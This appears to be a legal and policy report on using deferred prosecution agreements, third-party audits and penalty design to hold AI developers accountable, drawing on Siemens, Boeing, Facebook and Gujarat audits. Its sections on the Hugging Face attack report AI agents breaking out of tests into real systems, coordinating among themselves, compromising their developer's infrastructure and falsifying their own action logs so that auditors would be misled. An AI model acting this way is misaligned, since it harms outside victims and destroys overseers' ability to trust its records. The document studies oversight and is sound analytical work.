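DPAs became common after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed. Prosecutors had charged it over the destruction of documents about its client Enron, and thousands of employees who had done nothing wrong lost their jobs. A Harvard Law Review comment, *United States v. Fokker Services B.V.*, attributes the Justice Department's growing use of the agreements to the Andersen case. The newsletter Corporate Crime Reporter counted 23 deferred and non-prosecution agreements with major companies between 2002 and 2005, compared with 11 in the previous ten years.

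Deferred prosecution agreements suited cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the 1977 US law against bribing foreign officials. Prosecutors first used one in an FCPA case in December 2004, and most of their later FCPA settlements with companies took this form. Much of the evidence of foreign bribery is abroad, in the company's own files, so prosecutors depend on the company to find it. The company wants to avoid a conviction that might exclude it from government contracts. Evidence of AI break-ins is also in company files, though most developers depend less on government contracts.

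Siemens, a German engineering company, is the best-known example of reform after an FCPA case. It had paid about $1.4 billion in bribes around the world. In December 2008 it agreed to pay about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities and accepted a monitor for up to four years. Siemens replaced its chief executive and chairman, expanded its compliance staff to more than 500, and offered an amnesty to employees below the top ranks who disclosed what they knew. In 2013 it told Brazil's competition authority that it had taken part in a cartel for train contracts.

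That report suggests Siemens had become more willing to expose its own past. But the company had pleaded guilty to accounting crimes, not signed a DPA. German police had also raided its offices in 2006, and executives faced prosecution. The case is therefore evidence that a company can change under heavy pressure, but only weak evidence that a DPA would have been enough.

Ericsson, a Swedish maker of telecoms equipment, signed a deferred prosecution agreement in December 2019. It agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle American criminal and civil cases over bribery and false accounting in several countries, including Djibouti and China. Prosecutors later found that it had not handed over all the facts about the Djibouti and China schemes, and had not promptly reported evidence of possible misconduct in Iraq. In March 2023 Ericsson agreed to plead guilty to the deferred charges and pay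 another $206.7 million. It also accepted probation and an extra year with its monitor.

Ericsson breached the agreement by failing to disclose information. Prosecutors could establish this by comparing what the company knew with what it had told them, without having to judge whether its entire compliance programme was good enough. The extra payment took away the discount Ericsson had received for cooperating, so the company lost money by withholding information. The guilty plea still came more than three years after the agreement.

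### Boeing's two agreements

The 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically. Two of Boeing's technical pilots deceived the Federal Aviation Administration group that decided how much training the plane's pilots would need, so the group based its decision on incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS. Boeing's criminal penalty equalled what the company had saved by avoiding full simulator training, and was the lowest amount in the range that prosecutors calculated.

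Boeing got no credit for reporting itself, because it had not done so in time, and only partial credit for cooperating, because it had frustrated the investigation for the first six months. Prosecutors still decided that it did not need a monitor. They found that the deception had not been widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it, and they accepted Boeing's promise to report on its own progress.

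On 5 January 2024, two days before the term ended, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May, prosecutors declared that Boeing had broken the agreement. They gave their reasons in an attachment to the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Boeing had built an anti-fraud programme but had not extended it far enough into its factories. In its own assessments between 2021 and 2023, the company warned that doing assembly steps out of order could lead it to deliver an unsafe plane. Senior executives still prioritised keeping planes moving through the factory. The compliance office took no part in the assessments.

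Prosecutors had been receiving Boeing's reports since 2021 but announced a breach only after the accident. The families' lawyers argued that the accident had forced prosecutors to act. Either way, reports about an anti-fraud programme were a poor way to learn about problems on an assembly line. The original crime concerned what Boeing told a regulator, so prosecutors had to describe poor manufacturing as a fraud risk. If workers assembled a plane badly and kept incomplete records, Boeing might falsely certify to the FAA that the plane was safe.

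In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Order*, 2024). He objected that prosecutors would choose the company's monitor, that the monitor would report to them, and that the deal prevented him from requiring Boeing, as a condition of probation, to follow the monitor's anti-fraud recommendations. He also objected to a commitment to diversity in choosing the monitor, because he feared that prosecutors would consider race, though they insisted that they would choose on merit alone.

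The judge had set a trial date, but in May 2025 prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing instead. Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the crash victims' families. It also had to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, including what it had spent since July 2024. According to Radical Compliance's *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing*, the abandoned plea had included three years of probation and an independent monitor. Under the new deal, Boeing had no probation and could choose its own compliance consultant for two years.

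Fortune (2025) reports that the department defended the change by citing improvements at Boeing and the risk of losing before a jury. In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, Judge O'Connor called the claim about risk "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession covering every element of the crime. A jury had acquitted one of the technical pilots, but he had argued that he was a scapegoat for the company. O'Connor agreed with the families that the non-prosecution agreement did not secure enough accountability to keep passengers safe.

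He dismissed the charge anyway on 6 November 2025, because the law did not let him substitute his view of the public interest for the prosecutors'. Refusing would probably have achieved little, since the NPA bound the department not to prosecute even if he denied its request.

Some families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit rejected their case on 31 March in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The judges held that the families could no longer challenge the 2021 agreement because Boeing's breach had ended it, and that the victims' rights law gave the court no power to review the decision to dismiss the charge. In 2023 the same court had rejected an earlier challenge as premature. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer complained that the court had now told them they were too late. The court refused to rehear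 the case on 22 May, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

Boeing's case is a warning about using a DPA to reform engineering. The reforms addressed the legal charge, which concerned honesty with a regulator, and did not reach the factory in time. When they fell short, prosecutors found that Boeing had breached the deal but replaced it with one the Washington Legal Foundation (2025) considers about as favourable as a company can get, short of having the case dropped. The second deal gave the families more money, and some of them supported it. The FAA had also increased its own supervision of Boeing, but no federal agency could do the same for an AI developer.

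### How often do companies offend again?

In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said that 10–20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. ABB, a Swiss engineering group, resolved foreign bribery cases in 2004, 2010 and 2022. The bank UBS signed a non-prosecution agreement in 2012 over the manipulation of interest rates. Prosecutors cancelled it in 2015 because of misconduct in currency trading, and UBS pleaded guilty.

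Monaco's figure measures how many settlements involve a previous offender, not how many companies offend again after settling. It also counts unrelated crimes in different parts of very large companies, which attract more investigations and have more employees who might break the law. The figure therefore can't show whether DPAs work worse than convictions. Shirley's comparison of the two had mixed results.

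Prosecutors also have reasons both for and against punishing a repeat offence harshly. A company has less to fear from breaching its first DPA if it expects to get a second. But if any new offence automatically led to a conviction, a company on its first DPA would have a strong reason not to report a new offence.

### Why would a company look for its own violations?

Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, set out a more general version of this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). American law can make a company liable for an employee's crime no matter how hard the company tried to prevent it. A company that searches for crimes will deter some, but it will also produce evidence that prosecutors can use against it. If *n* is the number of crimes, *p* the chance that authorities learn of each one, and *F* the fine for each crime they learn of, the company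 can expect to pay *n* × *p* × *F*. Searching lowers *n* but raises *p*, so it may increase the total the company expects to pay.

Suppose the fine for each AI break-in is $100 million. A developer that barely checks its records has ten break-ins a year, and authorities learn of two, so it pays $200 million. If it searches properly and fixes what it finds, it has only six. But authorities can demand the results of its searches and learn of four, so it pays $400 million, twice as much for causing fewer break-ins.

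Credit for self-reporting can reverse this. If the developer reports all six break-ins and gets 75% off each fine, it pays $150 million, which is less than it would pay for barely checking. With 50% off, it would pay $300 million, and barely checking would still be cheaper. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a small discount may not give developers a financial reason to look for break-ins and report them.

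In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division made its rewards for cooperation more generous and predictable. It promised not to prosecute companies that voluntarily report a crime, cooperate fully and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as very serious harm or a recent similar offence. These companies must still give up their gains from the crime. A company that reports in good faith but doesn't meet every requirement can generally expect a non-prosecution agreement and 75% off the lowest fine in the range. A company that didn't report can get at most 50% off. The March 2026 policy extended this general approach across the department.

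In August 2025, the US Department of Justice declined to prosecute the insurer Liberty Mutual, which had reported bribes by its Indian subsidiary. The company gave up about $4.7 million in profits. A promise not to prosecute makes companies more willing to look for crimes by their employees, but it may also make them less careful to prevent those crimes. Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman (1997) therefore proposed that a company that reports a crime should still pay something, and a company that conceals one should pay much more.

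Meanwhile, the government reduced the chance that a company would be caught bribing foreign officials. On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a 180-day pause in new FCPA investigations, with exceptions, and a review of existing ones. In June the department told prosecutors to focus on cases involving criminal cartels, harm to American competitors, national security or serious misconduct. In Arlen's terms, the reward for reporting rose but *p* fell, so a company had less to fear from staying silent. But prosecutors generally have at least five years to bring an FCPA case, so a company that hides a bribe today cannot be sure that a later administration will ignore it.

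AI developers face a similar choice, though the victims can also report the crime. If its models' conduct was a crime, Anthropic's July disclosure would be a good candidate for credit, because two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. OpenAI would have more trouble getting credit over the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face announced the intrusion first. OpenAI's report might count only as a late one made in good faith. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the breach internally before telling the Australian government, and prosecutors would have to decide whether that was prompt. A blog post or an email to a foreign government would not satisfy the usual rule that a company must report to the department itself.

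### Terms for a break-in by an agent

If OpenAI and federal prosecutors negotiated a DPA over the Hugging Face attack, the agreed facts should record what the agents did, who saw unexpected internet access in May, and whom they told. They should also record what staff knew about the outage when they restarted the tests in July, and who approved the restart. Boeing's DPA required it to give prosecutors documents and make employees available for interviews, and barred it from publicly contradicting the facts it had admitted. The same terms would prevent OpenAI from giving customers a milder explanation than it gave prosecutors. Detailed facts might also help victims who sue, so the company would fight over the wording.

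The reforms should apply to the tests themselves, whatever the legal charge. At Boeing, the compliance office did not take part in the assessments that identified the danger. An AI developer could repeat this mistake by hiring lawyers to write a policy on hacking while its engineers kept approving tests as before. The agreement could instead set conditions for approving each test, as an injunction could. It could also include an amnesty like Siemens's, so that an employee who had ignored an earlier warning could come forward without losing their job.

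The breach terms are harder to write, because they must not discourage the company from searching its records. Prosecutors could match the response to what the company did:

| What the company does | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Finds an escape and reports it within three days | No breach, but it must find the cause before repeating the test |
| Skips a required check | A set payment and a longer term |
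| Reports an escape late | A ban on high-risk tests for several months |
| Hides an escape or alters its records | Prosecutors revive the charge |

Because the terms would be precise, prosecutors could establish most breaches from records, as they did with Ericsson. They would still need advice from engineers, and US courts could do little to correct them if they decided poorly.

This plan depends on a credible threat to revive the charge. A DPA normally follows a crime that prosecutors think they could prove, but the CFAA requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it. OpenAI could therefore admit every fact about the attack without admitting a crime. If it then broke the agreement, prosecutors would have a reliable account of the attack but perhaps no offence to charge. Prosecutors gave up a trial of Boeing even though its confession covered every element of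 the crime.

A DPA is arguably well suited to a doubtful case. The D.C. Circuit described such agreements as a middle option for prosecutors who think a conviction may be hard to obtain. OpenAI might sign to avoid years of uncertainty, and the public would get some reforms where it might otherwise get none. But a company with good lawyers will concede less when the charge is weak, so those reforms would probably be modest. The agreement would also leave the legal question open. Courts have tested relatively few of the Justice Department's broad readings of the FCPA, partly because companies usually settle. If the first AI case also settled, other developers would have to guess from a negotiated document what the CFAA forbids.

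Prosecutors could charge a developer without relying on the CFAA if someone there had lied to federal officials about a break-in or a safeguard. They charged Boeing for deceiving the FAA, not for the crashes. No federal prosecutor has publicly accused an AI developer of such a lie. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public, but it does so in a civil suit, which the state could settle with a court order instead of a DPA.

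## When does a mandatory audit find what is wrong?

Court orders and settlements often make a company hire an outside auditor so that officials don't have to rely on the company's own account of its reforms. But an auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to report what the company wants to hear. The best evidence on how much this affects audits comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

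### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired its own auditor, who had to visit three times, measure pollutants in the plant's water and air, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. To keep auditors honest, the scheme required them to have technical qualifications, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator disqualify firms for inaccurate reports.

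The rules did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. From all 473 eligible plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, they picked about half at random for the reform, which ran through 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings,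 usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant below the legal limit. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The reform made false passes about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully in the reformed plants, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors.

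Plants in the reformed group also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation is a unit based on how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as ordering a plant's electricity cut off, for plants far above the limit.

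Re-checks deter false reports even when they cover only a minority of readings. If checkers re-check 20% of readings at random, the chance that they include at least one of *k* falsified readings is 1 − 0.8<sup>*k*</sup>. That is 20% for one falsified reading and 89% for ten.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every reformed plant received all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and re-checks would be weak if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win business. The reform also had no clear effect on plants that ignored the audit requirement. In both years, roughly three in ten reformed plants submitted no audit.

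The researchers caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. A textile plant's chimney pollutes whenever the boiler runs, and an auditor can measure the emissions and compare them with a legal limit. But break-ins by AI agents are rare, and no instrument measures how safe a test is. In its first search, Anthropic found six runs out of 141,006 in which agents had entered real systems. If an auditor reads a random fraction *f* of the runs, the chance of seeing at least one of the six is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>6</sup>. An auditor who read 5% of the runs would have about a 26% chance, and would need to read about 39% to have a 95% chance. An auditor, like a monitor, would therefore have to search all the records with software.

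### Facebook's assessors

Facebook's case shows how an audit can fail even if the auditor reports honestly. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. Facebook settled, and the order required it to run a privacy programme and obtain an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid it.

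An academic, Aleksandr Kogan, later used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about the people who took it and their friends. Facebook estimated that this may have affected up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, and Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015. Yet PwC concluded in its assessment for the two years to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The affair became a public scandal in March 2018.

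PwC's task was to judge whether the controls in Facebook's privacy programme were working. Nothing suggests that it invented its results, as some of Gujarat's auditors apparently did, but the privacy lawyer Megan Gray pointed out in 2018 that such assessments can rely heavily on what managers say. A company can also pass one when its controls don't cover the real danger. For example, an assessor who visited OpenAI in June 2026 could truthfully have reported that it ran its hacking tests in a sandbox.

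In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove one it finds unsatisfactory. The assessor reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the company's compliance officers must certify that the company is following the order, and they risk personal penalties if they lie. Facebook must also tell the FTC and the assessor when someone has compromised the data of 500 or more users.

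Facebook still pays the assessor, but the new assessments seem to have been more critical. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with the 2019 order, citing gaps that the independent assessor had found in its privacy programme. Meta disputed the allegations. One case isn't enough to tell whether the stricter terms produced those findings or whether everyone looked harder after the scandal.

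### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

No law or court order required OpenAI to let outsiders study the attack on Hugging Face, but it invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, to do so. It also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate OpenAI's own findings, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The METR and Redwood investigation gives the best available picture of what a mandatory audit would involve.

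Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

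The investigators reconstructed how the agents had organised themselves and why they attacked Hugging Face. They also found that agents had learned to falsify their own records, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the records they evaluated contained such falsifications, all small. The agents could therefore have misled an auditor even if an honest company had handed over every log.

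OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators could therefore explain the agents' behaviour much better than the company's. A judge considering a remedy would also need to know how OpenAI handled its staff's warnings from May and whether the new safeguards work.

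OpenAI widened the investigators' access as the work went on. It had planned a single two-day visit, but invited them back to clarify how it had assembled the data. After they noted in a second draft that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and supplied a broader set. It may have done so partly because a published report could have mentioned the gap.

METR acknowledges that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". It worried that its report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident, and this affected some judgement calls during drafting and negotiations over redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but an auditor that takes no fee can still depend on companies for its next invitation, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on them for their next contract.

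### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its next large investigation, METR had deeper access but published a less informative report. The investigation examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which has little to do with break-ins, but the terms of the work would matter in any audit. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

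Access to unpublished material made a clear difference. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below double, but it said the true figure could plausibly be higher, and one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reviewer with only the public report could not have made that criticism with much confidence.

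Outsiders still cannot judge most of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

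Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company hardware and desks, and can use nearly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). People who work inside the company every day can notice a risky test that nobody thought to mention to a visitor.

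Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the arrangement began that it could not work. He wrote that METR has too few staff, shares a research centre with staff from AI labs, and has itself disclosed strong social ties between some of its people and employees of AI companies. Most importantly, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

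The criticism about staff and social ties would apply to almost any group that knows enough to do the job. A court order or law could fix the access problem by requiring the company to keep the auditors for a set term, whatever they find.

### The White House Accord

American developers will soon have more outside auditors. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

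The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also mentions a January date for board reviews.

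Faisal notes that a company faces no penalty under the accord for missing a date. Each company hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did, and because the scheme is voluntary, the company can decide what the auditor sees and what the public learns. Companies must also hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may have to agree with their clients on what counts as passing.

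The accord could still have some legal effect. If a company told the public that an independent auditor had checked its models when nobody had, the FTC or a state attorney general could treat the claim as deceptive. That would punish the false statement but would not guarantee that audits are done well.

### Conditions for a useful audit

The cases above suggest six conditions. Someone other than the company should choose the auditor and control the pay. The auditor should see raw records, including the unedited logs of agents' actions. The auditor should also be able to examine a test without warning the company, since Carnival's staff prepared ships before inspections. A second team should re-check some of the auditor's work. The results should be public as far as possible, and somebody should have the power to act on a bad result.

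The table scores each scheme against these conditions. A "partly" often hides a real difference, which the paragraphs below explain.

| Scheme | Independent choice and pay | Raw records | Surprise | Re-checks | Publication | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Gujarat, reformed | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Facebook, 2011 order | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
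| Facebook, 2019 order | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Partly | Partly | No | No | Mostly | No |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| White House Accord | No | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides | No |

METR scores "partly" for independence because the companies invited it, although neither paid it a fee. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund METR, while the companies supply access and free use of their models. Facebook's 2019 order scores "partly" for re-checks because the FTC can demand documents and testimony to test the assessor's conclusions but is not required to do so regularly.

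Gujarat's reform worked even though the audit reports were not published and plants knew when their auditor was coming. Only the repeat visits were unannounced. The public did not need to see the reports because the regulator received them and could penalise a plant. Publication matters more for AI developers in the United States, where no regulator yet has the job of reading such reports and acting on them. If Congress created such a regulator, audits could remain largely confidential and still change what companies do.

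Access for the auditor and a consequence for the company seem harder to do without. PwC's assessments had legal force behind them, but PwC did not look in the right place. METR looked in many of the right places but could not have stopped OpenAI from running another test. For break-ins by agents, the simplest consequence would be to bar a company from repeating a type of high-risk test until it has corrected the faults an auditor found. A judge could order this without anyone having to calculate a fine.

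Re-checks need some adaptation for AI, because a second team that repeats an agent's run cannot expect the same result. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that may suit AI better, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator or judge could have a trusted engineer add harmless signs of an escape to a few logs, then see whether the auditor finds them. An auditor who missed most of them would probably miss a real escape too.

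Some researchers, including Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubt that AI is ready for audits. Cotra took part in the OpenAI investigation but writes in a personal capacity. She argues that an auditor needs definite claims to check, and that developers make only vague ones about whether humans might lose control of AI. There is no settled method for measuring that danger. She would prefer outsiders to work like scientists, forming hypotheses and publishing as much evidence as they can.

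Cotra is persuasive about the largest risks, but many questions that matter for break-ins, such as whether anyone reviewed last week's alerts, have definite answers. An order could require an audit to answer those questions now and leave to open-ended research the harder question of what a model might do.

### Publication, trade secrets and security

Cotra gives three reasons for publishing the evidence. Publication lets rival companies copy safety methods that work, when law and custom make it hard to share the details privately. It lets scientists outside the industry take part in setting standards. It also lets readers judge whether an evaluator was careful, which makes it harder for a company to choose a friendly one. The last reason is especially relevant to the White House Accord, which lets companies choose their own auditors, because publication could partly make up for that.

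Like a monitor's report, a published audit could expose trade secrets or show other people how agents escaped. Information can also leak from the auditor. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The two METR reports suggest that the conflict is greater for some audits than others. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted. OpenAI limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and made them paraphrase the rest, but readers could still follow the argument. At Anthropic, the evidence concerned how quickly the company was advancing, which competitors would like to know. An audit of sandboxes and alerts should therefore need fewer redactions than an audit of research progress.

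An order could also give different readers different versions of the report. A judge or regulator would receive everything, a victim would promptly get whatever concerned its own systems, and the public would get the conclusions and a list of what the company had removed. The auditor could publish technical details of an escape route once developers had closed it. The company would propose redactions, but the judge would decide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a version of this for the Anthropic assessment, suggesting that Congress subpoena the company to see the full report.

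### Who could do the work?

The accord gives six companies less than four weeks to find auditors, and very few organisations have examined a leading developer from the inside. METR has done so repeatedly. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood, had also found new weaknesses.

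The main limit seems to be finding people with the right skills. Money seems to be less of a problem, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The Anthropic assessment took about 27 person-weeks, so doing something of that size four times a year at each of the six companies would occupy roughly 14 people full-time. But those people would need the same rare mix of skills as a monitor's team, and most who have it could earn far more at a developer.

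Large consulting firms could supply staff faster. Anthropic already uses Accenture and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, as evaluators, and it has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Accenture has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers, so the two firms will have to show that the evaluators work separately from the people who sell Claude. Hugging Face has a different potential conflict, since it may want to keep good relations with the whole industry.

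In Gujarat, when researchers offered auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of honest work, more volunteered than the experiment needed. A similar pool for AI could collect a fee from every developer that runs high-risk tests, and a regulator or court could assign auditors to companies and pay them from the pool. But Gujarat already had dozens of qualified firms. An AI pool would at first have to train people, and for a year or two its auditors might be able to examine only the most dangerous tests.

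## How large must a penalty be, and who should pay it?

An auditor may catch a developer skipping its safety checks, but skipping them can still be cheaper if the penalty is small. In 1968, the economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to work out how large a penalty must be. Let *G* be what a company gains from a violation, *F* the penalty, and *p* the chance that authorities catch and punish the company. A company that cares only about money will obey the law if *p* × *F* is greater than *G*, so *F* must exceed *G*/*p*.

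A developer gains by running a test without spending the time and money needed to make it safe, and seldom gains from the agent's break-in itself. Suppose one developer saves $20 million by avoiding a short delay, and another gains $1 billion by getting a model to market well before a rival.

| Chance of punishment (*p*) | Penalty needed for a $20 million gain | Penalty needed for a $1 billion gain |
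|---|---|---|
| 50% | $40 million | $2 billion |
| 20% | $100 million | $5 billion |
| 5% | $400 million | $20 billion |
| 1% | $2 billion | $100 billion |

*p* is probably low for break-ins by agents. Most of the victims in 2026 noticed nothing, and an authority that learns of a break-in must still prove that the developer broke a law. A developer can also lower *p* by not searching its records.

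The formula changes slightly for accidents, because a careless test usually ends without a break-in. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a break-in from 5% to 1%, and that authorities punish half of all break-ins. If the penalty is *F*, the precaution lowers the developer's expected penalty by 4% × 50% × *F*, which exceeds $2 million only if *F* is more than $100 million. If authorities punish only one break-in in ten, *F* must exceed $500 million.

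Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing even if an agent escapes. This makes the precaution slightly more attractive, so the penalty in the same example would need to exceed only $80 million. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

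### When a larger penalty stops working

A company cannot pay more than it has, so the $100 million penalty in the table would deter a start-up that has only $50 million no more than a $50 million penalty would. The law professor John Coffee called this the deterrence trap in 1981. If offences are hard to detect, the penalty needed to deter them may be more than the company can pay, and trying to collect it would mostly hurt employees and customers.

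OpenAI is far richer than that start-up. It has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source who spoke to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. But an accident could do more harm than OpenAI could pay for. Suppose a test has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected cost to society is $500 million, but a company that can lose at most $130 billion has an expected loss of only $130 million. It would turn down a $200 million precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would be well worth the money to everyone else. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, if any insurer would cover so large a loss. Otherwise an authority has to require the precaution in advance.

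A fine can also leave the people who made the decision unpunished. Shareholders pay most of it, while a manager who released a model on time may have collected a bonus and left the company years before a court rules. In its complaint, California blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If that is true, a fine will change little unless it leads the directors to change what they reward.

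### What is one violation worth in California?

California's Unfair Competition Law caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation, and the state is asking for the maximum for each violation it proves at trial, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). But the law does not define what counts as one violation, and the possible counts in the OpenAI case vary widely. The last column below compares each total penalty with annual revenue of $50 billion.

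| What the court counts | Number | Maximum penalty | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted | About 80 | $200,000 | 2 minutes |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | 18 minutes |
| Each agent on the message board | 1,200 | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| Each attacker action in Hugging Face's logs | 17,600 | $44 million | 8 hours |

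A court could reject any of these counts. Some losses of control may not have harmed anyone outside OpenAI, and agents that only used the message board may not have attacked anyone. OpenAI could argue that restarting the tests was one decision and therefore one violation, with a maximum penalty of $2,500.

California judges count violations in whatever way suits the case. In People v. Superior Court (Jayhill), a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, the state's supreme court counted the customers whom the sellers had misled, not each false statement. Counting victims would help OpenAI, because its 700 agents attacked one company.

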